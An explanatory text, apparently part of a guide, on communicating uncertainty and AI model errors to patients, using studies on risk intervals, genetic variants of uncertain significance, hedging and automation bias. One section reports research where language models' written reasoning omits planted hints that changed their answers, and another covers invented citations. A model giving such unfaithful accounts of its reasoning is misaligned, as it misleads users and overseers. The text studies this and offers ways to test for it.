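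Listeners easily confuse how likely an outcome is with how uncertain they are about it. In *Perceiving cancer-risks and heredity-likelihood in genetic-counseling* (Vos, Oosterwijk and colleagues, 2011), Dutch women who had taken a BRCA test about five years earlier gave their cancer risk as a percentage. Of 204 women, 69 answered exactly 50%, which the researchers took as a sign of uncertainty. "Fifty-fifty" can mean that half of such women get cancer, or that the speaker has no idea, so an explainer who hears it should ask which the speaker means.

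### Where doubt about a model's figure comes from

Most prediction models give a single number and no range. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should supply both. CRASH, a tool that predicts the outcome of traumatic brain injury, already does. For an imaginary 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. Every value in that interval is high, so the uncertainty hardly matters. IMPACT, another tool for the same injury, gives no interval, so its users can't tell whether the uncertainty matters.

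The first source of uncertainty is sample size. Riley and colleagues used the same method to build two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted one to 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and the other to a random 500 of those patients, of whom 35 died. They measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of records at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and fitting the model again. After 10,000 rounds, the spread of one patient's predictions shows how much they depend on which patients happened to be in the data. The small model put one person's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A screen that showed only "24%" would hide that this person's risk could plausibly be fairly low or very high.

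The developers' choices also make a prediction uncertain. They decide which items to consider, and predictions become less stable as they try more items on the same number of patients. They also decide how to turn a fitted model into one number. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The usual formula gives him a risk of 5.1%. Averaging over all the risks that are plausible for him, which Riley and colleagues consider more accurate, gives 4.7%, so he would decline the biopsy. This small difference matters only because he is so close to his threshold. Two different kinds of model can disagree by more than this, and an interval calculated for one of them doesn't account for the possibility that the other is right.

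Finally, the figure is less certain for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics, who get wider intervals because the model has learned from few people like them. Riley and colleagues cite a model that predicts whether cancer patients will need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for Asian or white patients.

An interval can show this only if the data represent the clinic's patients. Riley and colleagues give an example in which researchers checked a breast cancer model on new patients. Among those with a predicted recurrence risk of 20%, the interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%. The mismatch could be due to chance, or the model could be badly calibrated for those patients. A narrow interval from the developers therefore shows only that the model is stable on their data, though most listeners would assume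 it shows more.

### What patients told the researchers

Riley and colleagues consulted groups of patients and members of the public, who generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. In a group on Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer of bone and soft tissue, one member recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a "70% chance of survival" and now wondered how reliable that figure had been. This member thought an interval might have led to different treatment and would have let the family weigh effectiveness against side effects. The same person called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about a model's uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want the detail and asked whether the uncertainty matters when only one treatment exists.

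People who volunteer to advise researchers probably want more detail than the average patient. Riley and colleagues don't recommend giving every patient an interval. They note that a single risk is hard enough to explain and already contains the uncertainty of chance. They also cite the patient decision aid experts described earlier, who urge caution because the uncertainty an interval shows can be upsetting and nobody has established the best way to convey it.

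### When the result means "not known"

A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is a genetic change whose effect on health is unknown. This uncertainty is harder to explain because there is no figure to put a range around. People who receive this result can correctly repeat that the effect is unknown and still believe otherwise.

Vos, Otten and colleagues (2008), in *The counselees' view of an Unclassified Variant in BRCA1/2*, interviewed 24 Dutch women whose test had found a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) about three years earlier. They asked each woman what the counselor had told her and, separately, what she thought and felt about the result.

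| Meaning of the result | What the counselor had said, as the woman recalled it | The woman's own interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7 | 19 |
| Not informative | 16 | 5 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 |

Only 7 of the 24 gave the same answer to both questions. Of the 19 who saw the variant as harmful, 10 had undergone preventive surgery, compared with none of the other five.

The study can't show that misreading the result caused the operations. If interpretation and surgery were unrelated, a split at least this lopsided would still arise about one time in 20. A woman may also come to see her result as harmful after she has had surgery, and some women had family histories that could have justified an operation without a genetic test. Four of the 24 had by then learned that their variant was harmful, and five that it was not. Even so, at least 15 women thought their variant was harmful when nobody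 had shown that it was.

The counselors' letters may help to explain why. Twenty of the 24 letters described the variant as uninformative, but 13 called it a "mutation", 9 called it a "deviation", and only one used the word "variant". Twenty-one also set out the options for managing risk as if the result had been harmful. A reader could reasonably conclude that the counselor was more worried than the official classification suggested. Vos and colleagues found no link between the letters and the women's interpretations, but with so few women and such similar letters, they were unlikely to detect one. In their later survey, which included 76 women with a VUS, the gap between recall and interpretation was wider for a VUS than for a harmful or negative result. It was also slightly wider when the letter used the word "mutation" or "deviation".

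People also make the opposite mistake and take an uncertain result to be harmless. The 2008 paper cites a study in which 59% of those with a VUS reported that the test had found nothing harmful. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients* (Jacobs, Patch and Michie, 2018) describes similar mistakes about tests that found no suspicious change, a result that doesn't rule out a hereditary cause. Women who took this result as good news were elated or relieved, while the reactions of those who understood it ranged from acceptance to anger.

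A VUS does not always cause distress. In one study that Jacobs and colleagues include, ten people with a VUS were no more confused or anxious than people whose tests had found nothing. In Japan, *Psychological distress and cancer worry in unaffected relatives undergoing cascade testing* followed 123 healthy relatives of people with hereditary cancer risks. Two weeks after the results, those with a VUS had the lowest average distress score, at 2.4, compared with 4.8 among those with a negative result and 8.2 among those with a harmful variant. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, the type of result made no difference, but worry before the test strongly predicted distress afterwards. Low distress does not prove understanding, because a relative who mistook a VUS for an all-clear would also have been calm.

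### Materials made for a VUS

A patient with a VUS most needs to know that the result should not change her care. Cragun, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Evaluation of Novel Patient Educational Material*, explain that American guidelines base screening and surgery on personal and family history instead. They cite a large study in which 90% of the VUS results that laboratories later reclassified turned out to be harmless. Yet some patients have had breasts removed because a professional misread the result.

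Cragun and colleagues made a video and a set of handouts to prevent this. They began with earlier research and interviews with six women who had a VUS, then scored their drafts with a checklist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The first version scored 60%, partly because it had three main messages instead of one and gave some risks only as percentages. Revisions raised the score to 90%.

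Most usefully, the design separates two things a patient might tell her relatives. One handout lists the pros and cons of sharing the VUS, which is a matter of preference because it doesn't affect the relatives' care. Another gives reasons to share the family's history of cancer, which can affect their care. The researchers also replaced a picture of scales, which some patients disliked, with a shrugging figure.

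Ten people with a VUS reviewed the final version of the materials. They found it clear and said they would share it, and one said, "I now know what to do and that makes it not so scary." There was no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the materials prevented unnecessary operations. The principle is still sound and easy to apply to AI. When a program can't classify an image, for example, the patient needs to hear that the result is unknown and what the doctor will rely on instead.

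For a VUS, a counselor could say: "The laboratory found a change in one of your genes, and nobody knows yet whether it affects your risk of cancer. By itself, it isn't a reason for surgery or extra scans. My recommendations depend on your family history, which is the same as before the test."

### Counselors disagree about how much to disclose

Counselors vary widely in how much they tell people about uncertainty before testing. In *Uncertainty related to multigene panel testing for cancer* (Medendorp, Hillen and colleagues, 2018), 38 Dutch counselors discussed tests that examine many cancer genes at once and so produce uncertain results more often. One said it makes sense to focus on the well-known genes because there is more to say about them. A surprised colleague asked, "You don't talk about uncertain variants?" Many counselors said less about uncertainty to people with little education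 or a recent cancer diagnosis. Of 12 people who had received counseling, several struggled to recall which uncertainties their counselor had mentioned, and one thought the subject had hardly come up.

An explainer can talk about uncertainty for half an hour without finding out what the listener is unsure about. *‘We don’t know for sure’* (Medendorp, Hillen and colleagues, 2019) recorded 29 counselors, each with an actor playing a man who had had three types of cancer. The counselors expressed uncertainty 1,207 times, or more than once a minute. Of these statements, 93.7% concerned science, such as what a result might mean. Only 0.3%, or about four statements, concerned personal matters, such as how the patient would live with an unclear answer. When the patient voiced uncertainty of his own, 66% of the counselors' replies left him no room to say more.

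Discomfort may be part of the reason. For *Is no news good news?* (2010), Ardern-Jones, Kenen and colleagues interviewed 12 British professionals about inconclusive BRCA tests that had found no variant. Nine found these results difficult to discuss. One oncologist said that having no answer to give could feel like failure.

### The Dutch video experiment

The same Dutch group then tested whether the way a counselor discusses uncertainty makes a difference. In *A randomized experimental study to test the effects of discussing uncertainty* (2021), Medendorp, Hillen and colleagues showed each of 224 people who had previously had genetic counseling one of six versions of a filmed consultation. The viewers imagined themselves as the patient, who was deciding whether to have a test of many genes.

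The versions combined two amounts of information with three kinds of reply. According to the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met mensen, the comprehensive version resembled current practice, while the other covered similar content but spent much less time on the uncertainties. When the patient expressed uncertainty, the counselor did one of the following:

- gave more information, as counselors usually do;
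- invited the patient to say more about the feeling;
- described uncertainty as normal and pointed out that it could turn out well or badly.

The main result was that neither the amount of information nor the kind of reply changed how uncertain viewers felt or how much they remembered.

Some other outcomes did differ. Viewers were most satisfied when the counselor kept to the essentials and responded to uncertainty by giving information or making room for feelings (p = 0.002). But viewers of the comprehensive version felt less steered toward having the test (p = 0.005), so satisfaction was again a poor guide to whether people felt steered.

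People who tolerated uncertainty poorly, or who were generally anxious, felt less confident that they had understood the comprehensive version (p = 0.025). People who liked to seek information felt less uncertain (p = 0.003) and trusted the counselor more (p = 0.028) when the counselor responded to uncertainty by giving information. Medendorp and colleagues conclude that the effect of discussing uncertainty depends mainly on the person.

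That conclusion is plausible but rests on the weaker half of the evidence. The register lists nine outcomes and many more traits, and with so many comparisons, a few p-values around 0.03 could easily arise by chance. The register also lists only the feeling of uncertainty as a primary outcome and recall as secondary, whereas the published paper lists both as primary. This makes little difference here because neither showed an effect. A larger limitation is that the viewers watched someone else's pre-test consultation. People who have just received an unclear result of their own may react more strongly.

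It makes sense for an explainer to begin with the essentials and then ask how much more the person wants. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require guessing anyone's personality.

### What the practice guidance is based on

Much of the other advice on this subject is opinion. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* (Medendorp, Stiggelbout and colleagues, 2021) found 47 publications with advice for clinicians on discussing uncertainty aloud, but only 23 based that advice on empirical findings. The reviewers condensed the advice into 13 recommendations for preparing for the discussion, informing patients, and helping them cope.

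Some of the advice conflicts. Researchers who observed genetic consultations recommended being explicit about how much evidence supports a diagnosis. Others, who ran a video experiment with parents, recommended that doctors name the most likely diagnosis without adding "I'm not sure". An older study likewise found that saying "I don't know" reduced patients' confidence, but looking something up or asking a colleague did no harm and sometimes helped.

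The conflict comes largely from what the researchers measured. The video experiment judged wording by its effect on trust and on how competent the doctor seemed. If a doctor is unsure, wording that keeps trust high by leaving out the doubt produces overtrust. In another study the reviewers cite, uncertainty reduced patients' satisfaction most when the doctor did nothing to help them manage it. "I'm not sure, so I'm going to ask a colleague this afternoon" is as honest as "I'm not sure", and it gives the patient a next step.

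### Ranges, hedges and trust

Explainers can express uncertainty about a figure as a numerical range ("between 4 and 15") or in words ("it could be somewhat higher or lower"). *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this choice. In total, 5,780 people read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, and one experiment ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty in both formats. Their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

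A likely reason is that a range shows how far off the figure could be, while a hedge does not. "Somewhat higher" could mean 9 in 100 or 30 in 100, so a suspicious reader can imagine the worst. However, these experiments used public statistics, and people may react differently to a range for their own risk of disease.

Saying that the evidence is poor reduces trust more. In 2022, Claudia Schneider and colleagues reported three experiments with 6,489 people, using information about Covid-19. People trusted the information less, and relied on it less in their decisions, when the evidence was labeled low quality. Labeling the quality uncertain had a similar effect. This is awkward for someone explaining a model that nobody has checked locally, but it isn't a reason to withhold that fact, since people should rely less on such a model.

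The evidence from genetics is just as mixed. Cannizzo and colleagues found that studies often describe the link between uncertainty and trust as indirect, through some other factor. One study they reviewed suggests that trust in science can also make patients feel less uncertain about their results. They recommend helping people feel comfortable with uncertainty that nobody can remove.

### When a language model sounds sure

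A language model's answer often includes hedges or assurances, such as "this is most likely" or "I am confident that". In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared how often a model's answers were correct, the confidence calculated from the model's internal probabilities, and the confidence of people who read the model's answer and explanation.

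Readers overestimated how often the model's standard answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers could, so the model contained useful information that its usual prose did not convey. When the wording was changed to match the internal confidence, readers' judgments moved closer to the model's real accuracy.

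In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge, people were less inclined to agree with it and more accurate overall, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

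Because hedges influence people, it matters whether they reflect how likely an answer is to be correct. A language model produces the words "I am confident" in the same way as the rest of its answer, by choosing words that fit what came before. Its training may have rewarded assured answers because people preferred them. This process doesn't guarantee that the phrase appears more often with correct answers than with wrong ones. A doctor who says "I'm confident" may also be wrong, but colleagues know that doctor's record, and a doctor who is often confidently wrong may be held accountable.

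The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones may match their wording to their accuracy much better. An organization can test its own model by asking it questions with known answers and sorting the responses by how much confidence they express. If 95 of 100 confident answers are right but only 60 of 100 hedged ones are, the wording helps predict whether an answer is right. If both groups are right 80 times in 100, the wording doesn't help, and the explainer should leave it out when passing on the answer. The test has to use the kind of questions that listeners will ask, and staff should repeat it when the model changes.

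Without such a check, an explainer can say, "The program's answer would sound just as sure if it were wrong. I've checked the dose against the official guideline, but I haven't been able to confirm the rest."

### What to say in the worked example, and what to leave out

If the clinic followed up 108 flagged people, the explainer can add one sentence about the doubt to the earlier wording: "Of every 100 people the program flags here, about 8 have the disease and about 92 don't. We've only followed up about 100 people, so the real number could be as low as 4 or as high as 15. I'd recommend the blood test in either case, and it will tell us whether you have the disease." The second sentence covers doubt about the figure, and the last addresses chance by telling the patient that the test will show whether they have the disease. Nobody has tested this wording.

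A clinic that has not followed up any patients can't honestly give that reason. If it calculated the 8 in 100 from the vendor's accuracy figures and a guess at the base rate, it can get a range by repeating the calculation with a low and a high guess. Base rates of 5 and 20 per 1,000, for example, give about 4 and 16 in 100. The explainer should then say that the clinic calculated the figure and has not checked it on its own patients.

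Often the range can stay out of the conversation. There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose an operation has the value A for a person who is sick and B for one who is healthy. If the person's risk r is itself uncertain, the expected value of operating is:

mean of r × A + (1 − mean of r) × B

The formula uses only the average risk, so a patient who must choose today, without more information, would make the same choice whether the range is narrow or wide. The range is useful when she could wait, take another test or look for a better model. Riley and colleagues quote a similar argument from other statisticians, that doubt about a decision shows whether to seek more evidence.

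Their example is an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide that even a 10% risk doesn't justify a biopsy, so the range wouldn't affect his decision. A healthy 40-year-old has many more years to lose and might want further tests before ruling out a biopsy. In the worked example, a blood test is sensible whether the risk is 4 in 100 or 15 in 100, so an explainer who gives only "about 8 in 100" to a frightened or exhausted listener has not misled her about the choice. If the next step were an operation that she would accept only above 10 in 100, leaving out the range would hide that her risk could be above or below that threshold.

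Leaving out detail is also defensible when the listener has said she doesn't want it or an emergency leaves no time, as long as the explainer knows the range and gives it if she asks. Leaving it out to get her to agree is not defensible. One paper in the scoping review suggests communicating more uncertainty when the goal is the patient's autonomy than when it is persuasion. The Dutch experiment offers some evidence that people feel more steered when they hear less, so an explainer who wants a particular decision should be especially reluctant to leave out the range.

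## Describing where the model tends to fail

A range such as 4 to 15 in 100 describes uncertainty about the average for everyone the program flags. A listener may also have a reason to doubt her own result, for example because her photograph was blurred, or because she is 15 and the developers tested the program only on adults. Models fail in recurring ways, called error modes, and an explainer who knows them can warn her about the one that applies to her.

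The usual alternative is a general warning that AI can make mistakes, which does little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false answers from chatbots and similar programs. In one, the standard ChatGPT warning did not significantly change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, information about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them.

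### Five common failures

The best-documented failure occurs when a model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. The patterns it learned from one set of scanners, settings and patients may not hold elsewhere. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* describes seven published accounts of hospitals using AI to read prostate scans. In all seven, the AI ranked patients less well than earlier publications had suggested, with an AUROC 5% to 31% lower. Users can't detect this problem from the score alone. As *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out, a program built to always give an opinion will give one even about a lesion unlike any in its training data.

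These errors may more often be false alarms than missed cases. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models lost up to 24% in specificity at outside sites, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%. If specificity in the worked example fell by 24 points, from 90% to 66%, the model would wrongly flag 337 of the 990 healthy people instead of 99. Only about 3 in 100 flagged people would then have the disease, instead of 8. An explainer could say, "The program learned from a different type of scanner, and on ours it may raise more false alarms."

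Models also tend to do worse for people who were rare in the training data. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review about high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, notes that the training data often lack variety in age, race and body weight. It names children with the disease as one group for whom AI performs less well. A good overall accuracy figure can hide this. A model that is right for 875 of 950 adults but only 25 of 50 children is still right for 90% of the 1,000 patients. A clinician could tell a parent, "The developers tested this program mostly on adults, so we don't know how often it's wrong for children your daughter's age."

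Some models predict a substitute for what the user cares about, usually because the substitute is easier to find in the records. *Toward universal representations of the living* discusses widely used risk programs that learned from the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Cost depends on illness, but also on whether people can get to a doctor, so marginalized patients may be sicker than others with the same score. Accuracy figures won't reveal this, because a program can predict costs perfectly and still mislead about illness. The person explaining the score can say, "This score predicts what your care will cost, not how ill you are, so it may be too low if you've had trouble getting care."

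A model can also rely on a cue that has nothing to do with the disease. The same paper describes models for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays that used traces of the scanner's brand or one site's way of taking X-rays, and did much worse at other sites. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can score well there by recognizing the machine. It will then tend to give false alarms for people without pneumonia who are X-rayed in bed, and to miss pneumonia in people who walk to the X-ray room. An explainer could say, "The program may be reacting to the portable machine as well as to your lungs, so its score could be too high."

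Language models sometimes invent facts, because a false statement can fit the text before it as well as a true one. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for submitting citations that AI had made up. The listener needs to know which part of the answer is in doubt, so the person explaining it might say, "The program cites an article that I can't find, so please don't rely on that part."

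### Why a language model's own explanation may not help

Asking a language model why it gave an answer may not reveal a failure, because its explanation does not necessarily describe what produced the answer. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even with ordinary questions, models sometimes wrote justifications that left out a systematic bias in their answers, or solved problems using clearly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but still did it.

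Researchers often test such explanations by planting a hint, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favors answer B. If the model switches its answer to B and the explanation never mentions the professor, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared how often models acknowledged hints in their written reasoning and in their final answers, which are usually all a patient sees. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 93% of cases and in its answer in none. Two other models acknowledged it in their reasoning in about 98% of cases, but in their answers in only 3% and 5%. These are rough counts from keyword searches, but the gap is very wide.

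*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection, since every explanation leaves something out and the steps it does list may have contributed to the answer. But the omitted part matters to a listener if it changed the answer.

An explainer can test a model's stated reasons by changing what the prompt includes. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's headache to a language model and adds that a colleague suspects migraine. The model answers "migraine" and lists several symptoms as reasons. The doctor can ask again in new conversations, a few times with the colleague's opinion and a few times without it. If the answer changes when the opinion is missing, the symptoms were not the whole reason. In either case, the doctor can tell the patient: "The program listed these reasons, but I can't tell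 whether they led to its answer. I've checked them against your symptoms myself."

### An experiment on disclosing a limitation

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about a program's limitations helps untrained people judge its outputs. In the study, 418 British adults each saw 15 outputs from a program that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each output included an image of the skin, a melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. Participants rated each output from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The 10% who best estimated the program's accuracy could earn a bonus.

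Beforehand, each participant received one of five introductions:

- no example outputs;
- examples in which the program was confident;
- examples in which it was not confident;
- one example of each kind;
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the output, even though the skin was the same.

Each participant also saw one of five sets of cases, and the program did better on some sets than others. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between participants' ratings and six benchmarks of the program's actual performance, such as its accuracy.

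Only the introduction with the demonstration reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. Compared with people who saw no examples, those who learned about the limitation differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which outputs were right.

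This supports disclosure less than it first appears to. People who learned about the limitation rated their trust in the outputs at about 73 on average, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples. Whether the higher ratings were better calibrated depends on the benchmark. To isolate the effect of disclosing the limitation, the group has to be compared with people who saw one example of each kind without the demonstration, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

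Ventura and colleagues also conclude that which cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust was calibrated, and the introduction about 3%. But the researchers calculated most of the benchmarks from the set itself, so someone who rated every output 70 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

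### An experiment on describing performance

Ventura and colleagues measured only people's opinions of the outputs. In another experiment, people made decisions with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had been right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment in detail, and *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses its results to advise doctors.

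The 272 participants, all American adults, read facts such as age, education and working hours about 40 real Californians and guessed whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups also saw an AI's guess, which was right for 32 of the 40 people.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's guess | 79.0% |
| The guess, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
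| The guess, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The guess, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, with about 33 correct answers compared with 31. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned people to the four groups with AI but collected data from the group without AI separately.

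Gurney and colleagues conclude that telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it performed on similar past cases did. The table is consistent with this, although showing the AI's confidence helped at least as much. They also say that the information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the detailed results suggest the opposite.

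Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four came with low figures for both the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people, and four came with misleadingly high figures for both. When the figures were low, people who saw the accuracy figure had about 45% lower odds of following the wrong guess than people who saw the guess alone. When the figures were high, the odds nearly doubled for people who saw the accuracy figure and nearly tripled for people who saw the confidence figure, though the difference between these two groups was not significant.

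Telling people how often the program is right in similar cases therefore helps when it leads them to notice a mistake and does harm when it leads them to miss one. It is still more useful than giving an overall figure, because it gives people a reason to treat some outputs differently from others. But the task was guessing incomes, which is very different from making medical decisions, and no doctors took part. An explainer who tells a patient that the program is usually right for people like her should also tell her what would show that it is wrong in her case.

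### Turning a known failure into a warning

Naming a failure is not always enough to help people correct it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people identify fake hotel reviews, types of landscape in satellite images, or species of birds. Some saw an AI's guesses, and some of these people also saw a warning about the kinds of cases where the AI did badly. One warning gave the AI's accuracy on such cases as only 20%.

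People who saw the warnings did better than people without AI in two of the three tasks, though not significantly better overall than people who saw only the AI's guesses. With birds, the warnings helped people tell apart two woodpeckers that the AI often confused. With hotel reviews, the warnings did not help on the reviews they covered. The AI was right about only 20% of those reviews, and each review was either real or fake, so people could have done well by choosing the opposite of the AI's guess. Apparently they did not realize this, and nothing on the screen suggested it.

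Cabrera and colleagues recommend warnings that people can act on, that are simple, and that cover only common or serious failures. For an explainer, this means naming the failure that bears on this case, saying which way it would push the result, and saying what check would catch it. The last two differ from one failure to another:

| Failure | Likely effect on the result | A check that could catch it |
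|---|---|---|
| A scanner or photograph unlike the training data | Often a false alarm, but it could go either way | A new image, or a specialist who reads the scan without seeing the score |
| A patient from a group that was rare in the training data | Unknown, unless someone has measured the errors in that group | A diagnostic test that does not depend on the model |
| A score that predicts cost instead of illness | Too low for people who have received little care | An examination and questions about symptoms |
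| Reliance on a scanner or ward instead of the disease | Too high if sick patients usually had that scanner or ward, too low if healthy ones did | A second image from a different machine |
| An invented fact | No consistent direction | Looking up the original source |

For Cynthia, the most likely problem is an incomplete chart. Her nurse could check for this with a question that Cynthia can answer on the spot: "The program only uses what's in your record. If you've had depression that nobody wrote down, its estimate is probably too low. Have you ever felt that way before?"

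A clinician could tell a patient whose mole photograph is blurred, "This photo is a bit blurred, and blur can raise or lower the program's score. I'll take a sharper one and then examine the mole myself." If explainers don't know which way the score is off, they should say so, as in this example, because a guess could make the patient too worried or too relaxed.

Explainers should not expect patients to reach these conclusions from technical facts. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 American patients to compare labels for an imaginary smartwatch program that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, official approval, review by a health professional and evidence of a benefit over usual care each made patients more likely to trust the program. Whether it had been tested on patients outside the group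 used to develop it had little effect, even though many models do worse on such patients. A plain statement such as "They've never tested it at a hospital like ours" is harder to overlook than a line about validation.

The check also has to be available. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify chest X-rays without a trained reader on site. They report that patients are not told that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to request a human check. A person whose tuberculosis the software misses may go home untreated and infect others. Telling patients the error rate would help them far more if the clinic also offered a sputum test to those who keep coughing after a negative result.

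### Whether warnings make people ignore good advice

Hearing about a model's failures could lead people to ignore it when it is right, and several experiments support this worry. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some first practiced on eight reviews, looking for mistakes in the AI's advice and explanations. The advice was wrong for half of those reviews. Afterwards, these people relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. When they saw its weaknesses early in the practice, they underestimated how good it was.

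In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from a language model on law school admission questions and on the number of beans in a jar. They added a disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, or gave advice that only implied the answer. These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell the two apart, and only on the admission questions.

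Relying less on a model can also be sensible. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to make diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used it less when they saw more errors, as they should. Mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones, so failing at easy tasks may put people off less than one might fear.

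Specific information seems less likely to discourage people from relying on the AI. In a study by Ventura and colleagues, people who were told about a limitation trusted the outputs more than those who saw no examples. Cabrera and colleagues found that warnings about some kinds of case did not change trust ratings and led people to rely more on the AI in the other cases. Behzad and colleagues gave three groups information about the AI's performance, and all three followed the AI more often than the group that saw only its guesses. None of these participants was deciding about their own health, and a frightened patient may react more strongly.

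People may also respond too little to a warning. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people followed wrong recommendations even when the system showed very low confidence and they could usually do the task without help. Both errors can occur in the same setting. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a randomized study of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Participants disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of cases and changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to wrong ones after seeing the AI's assessment.

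The worry about warnings is therefore a good reason to avoid listing every known failure, but not to withhold the one that applies. Suppose a program gives 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. If a vague warning leads people to reject 20 outputs at random, they will lose about 18 right answers and avoid about 2 wrong ones. Now suppose 10 of the outputs came from blurred photographs and 6 of those were wrong. A warning about blur would lead people to question those 10 outputs, which include 6 of the 10 mistakes and only 4 right answers. If people respond by taking sharper photographs, they need not lose those 4 either.

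## Preventing overtrust in the explainer and the listener

Warning Cynthia that her chart may be incomplete only works if her nurse is still willing to doubt the 32%. If the nurse has already accepted it, Cynthia may hear a wrong estimate from someone she has good reason to believe. Ankolekar (2026) points out that a clinician who has deferred to an algorithm may pass on its conclusion instead of an independent assessment. The clinician then appears to be checking the algorithm's output but isn't.

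Patients trust doctors far more than AI. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 153 of 229 patients said the physician's diagnosis should count if a physician and an AI disagreed, and only 6 chose the AI's. A participant in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) read information more critically when it was labeled as AI-generated. Another trusted professionals because they have "moral and professional obligations" not to misinform people. That reason is sensible if the professional has checked the AI's output.

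### The two errors of automation bias

Overtrust means relying on a model more than its reliability warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. In the worked example, the model wrongly flags 99 healthy people and misses 1 sick one. Automation bias could lead a doctor to start treating one of the 99 because of the flag, or to send the sick person home without asking about symptoms because there was no flag.

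*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea of overtrust to aviation research and highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so these figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

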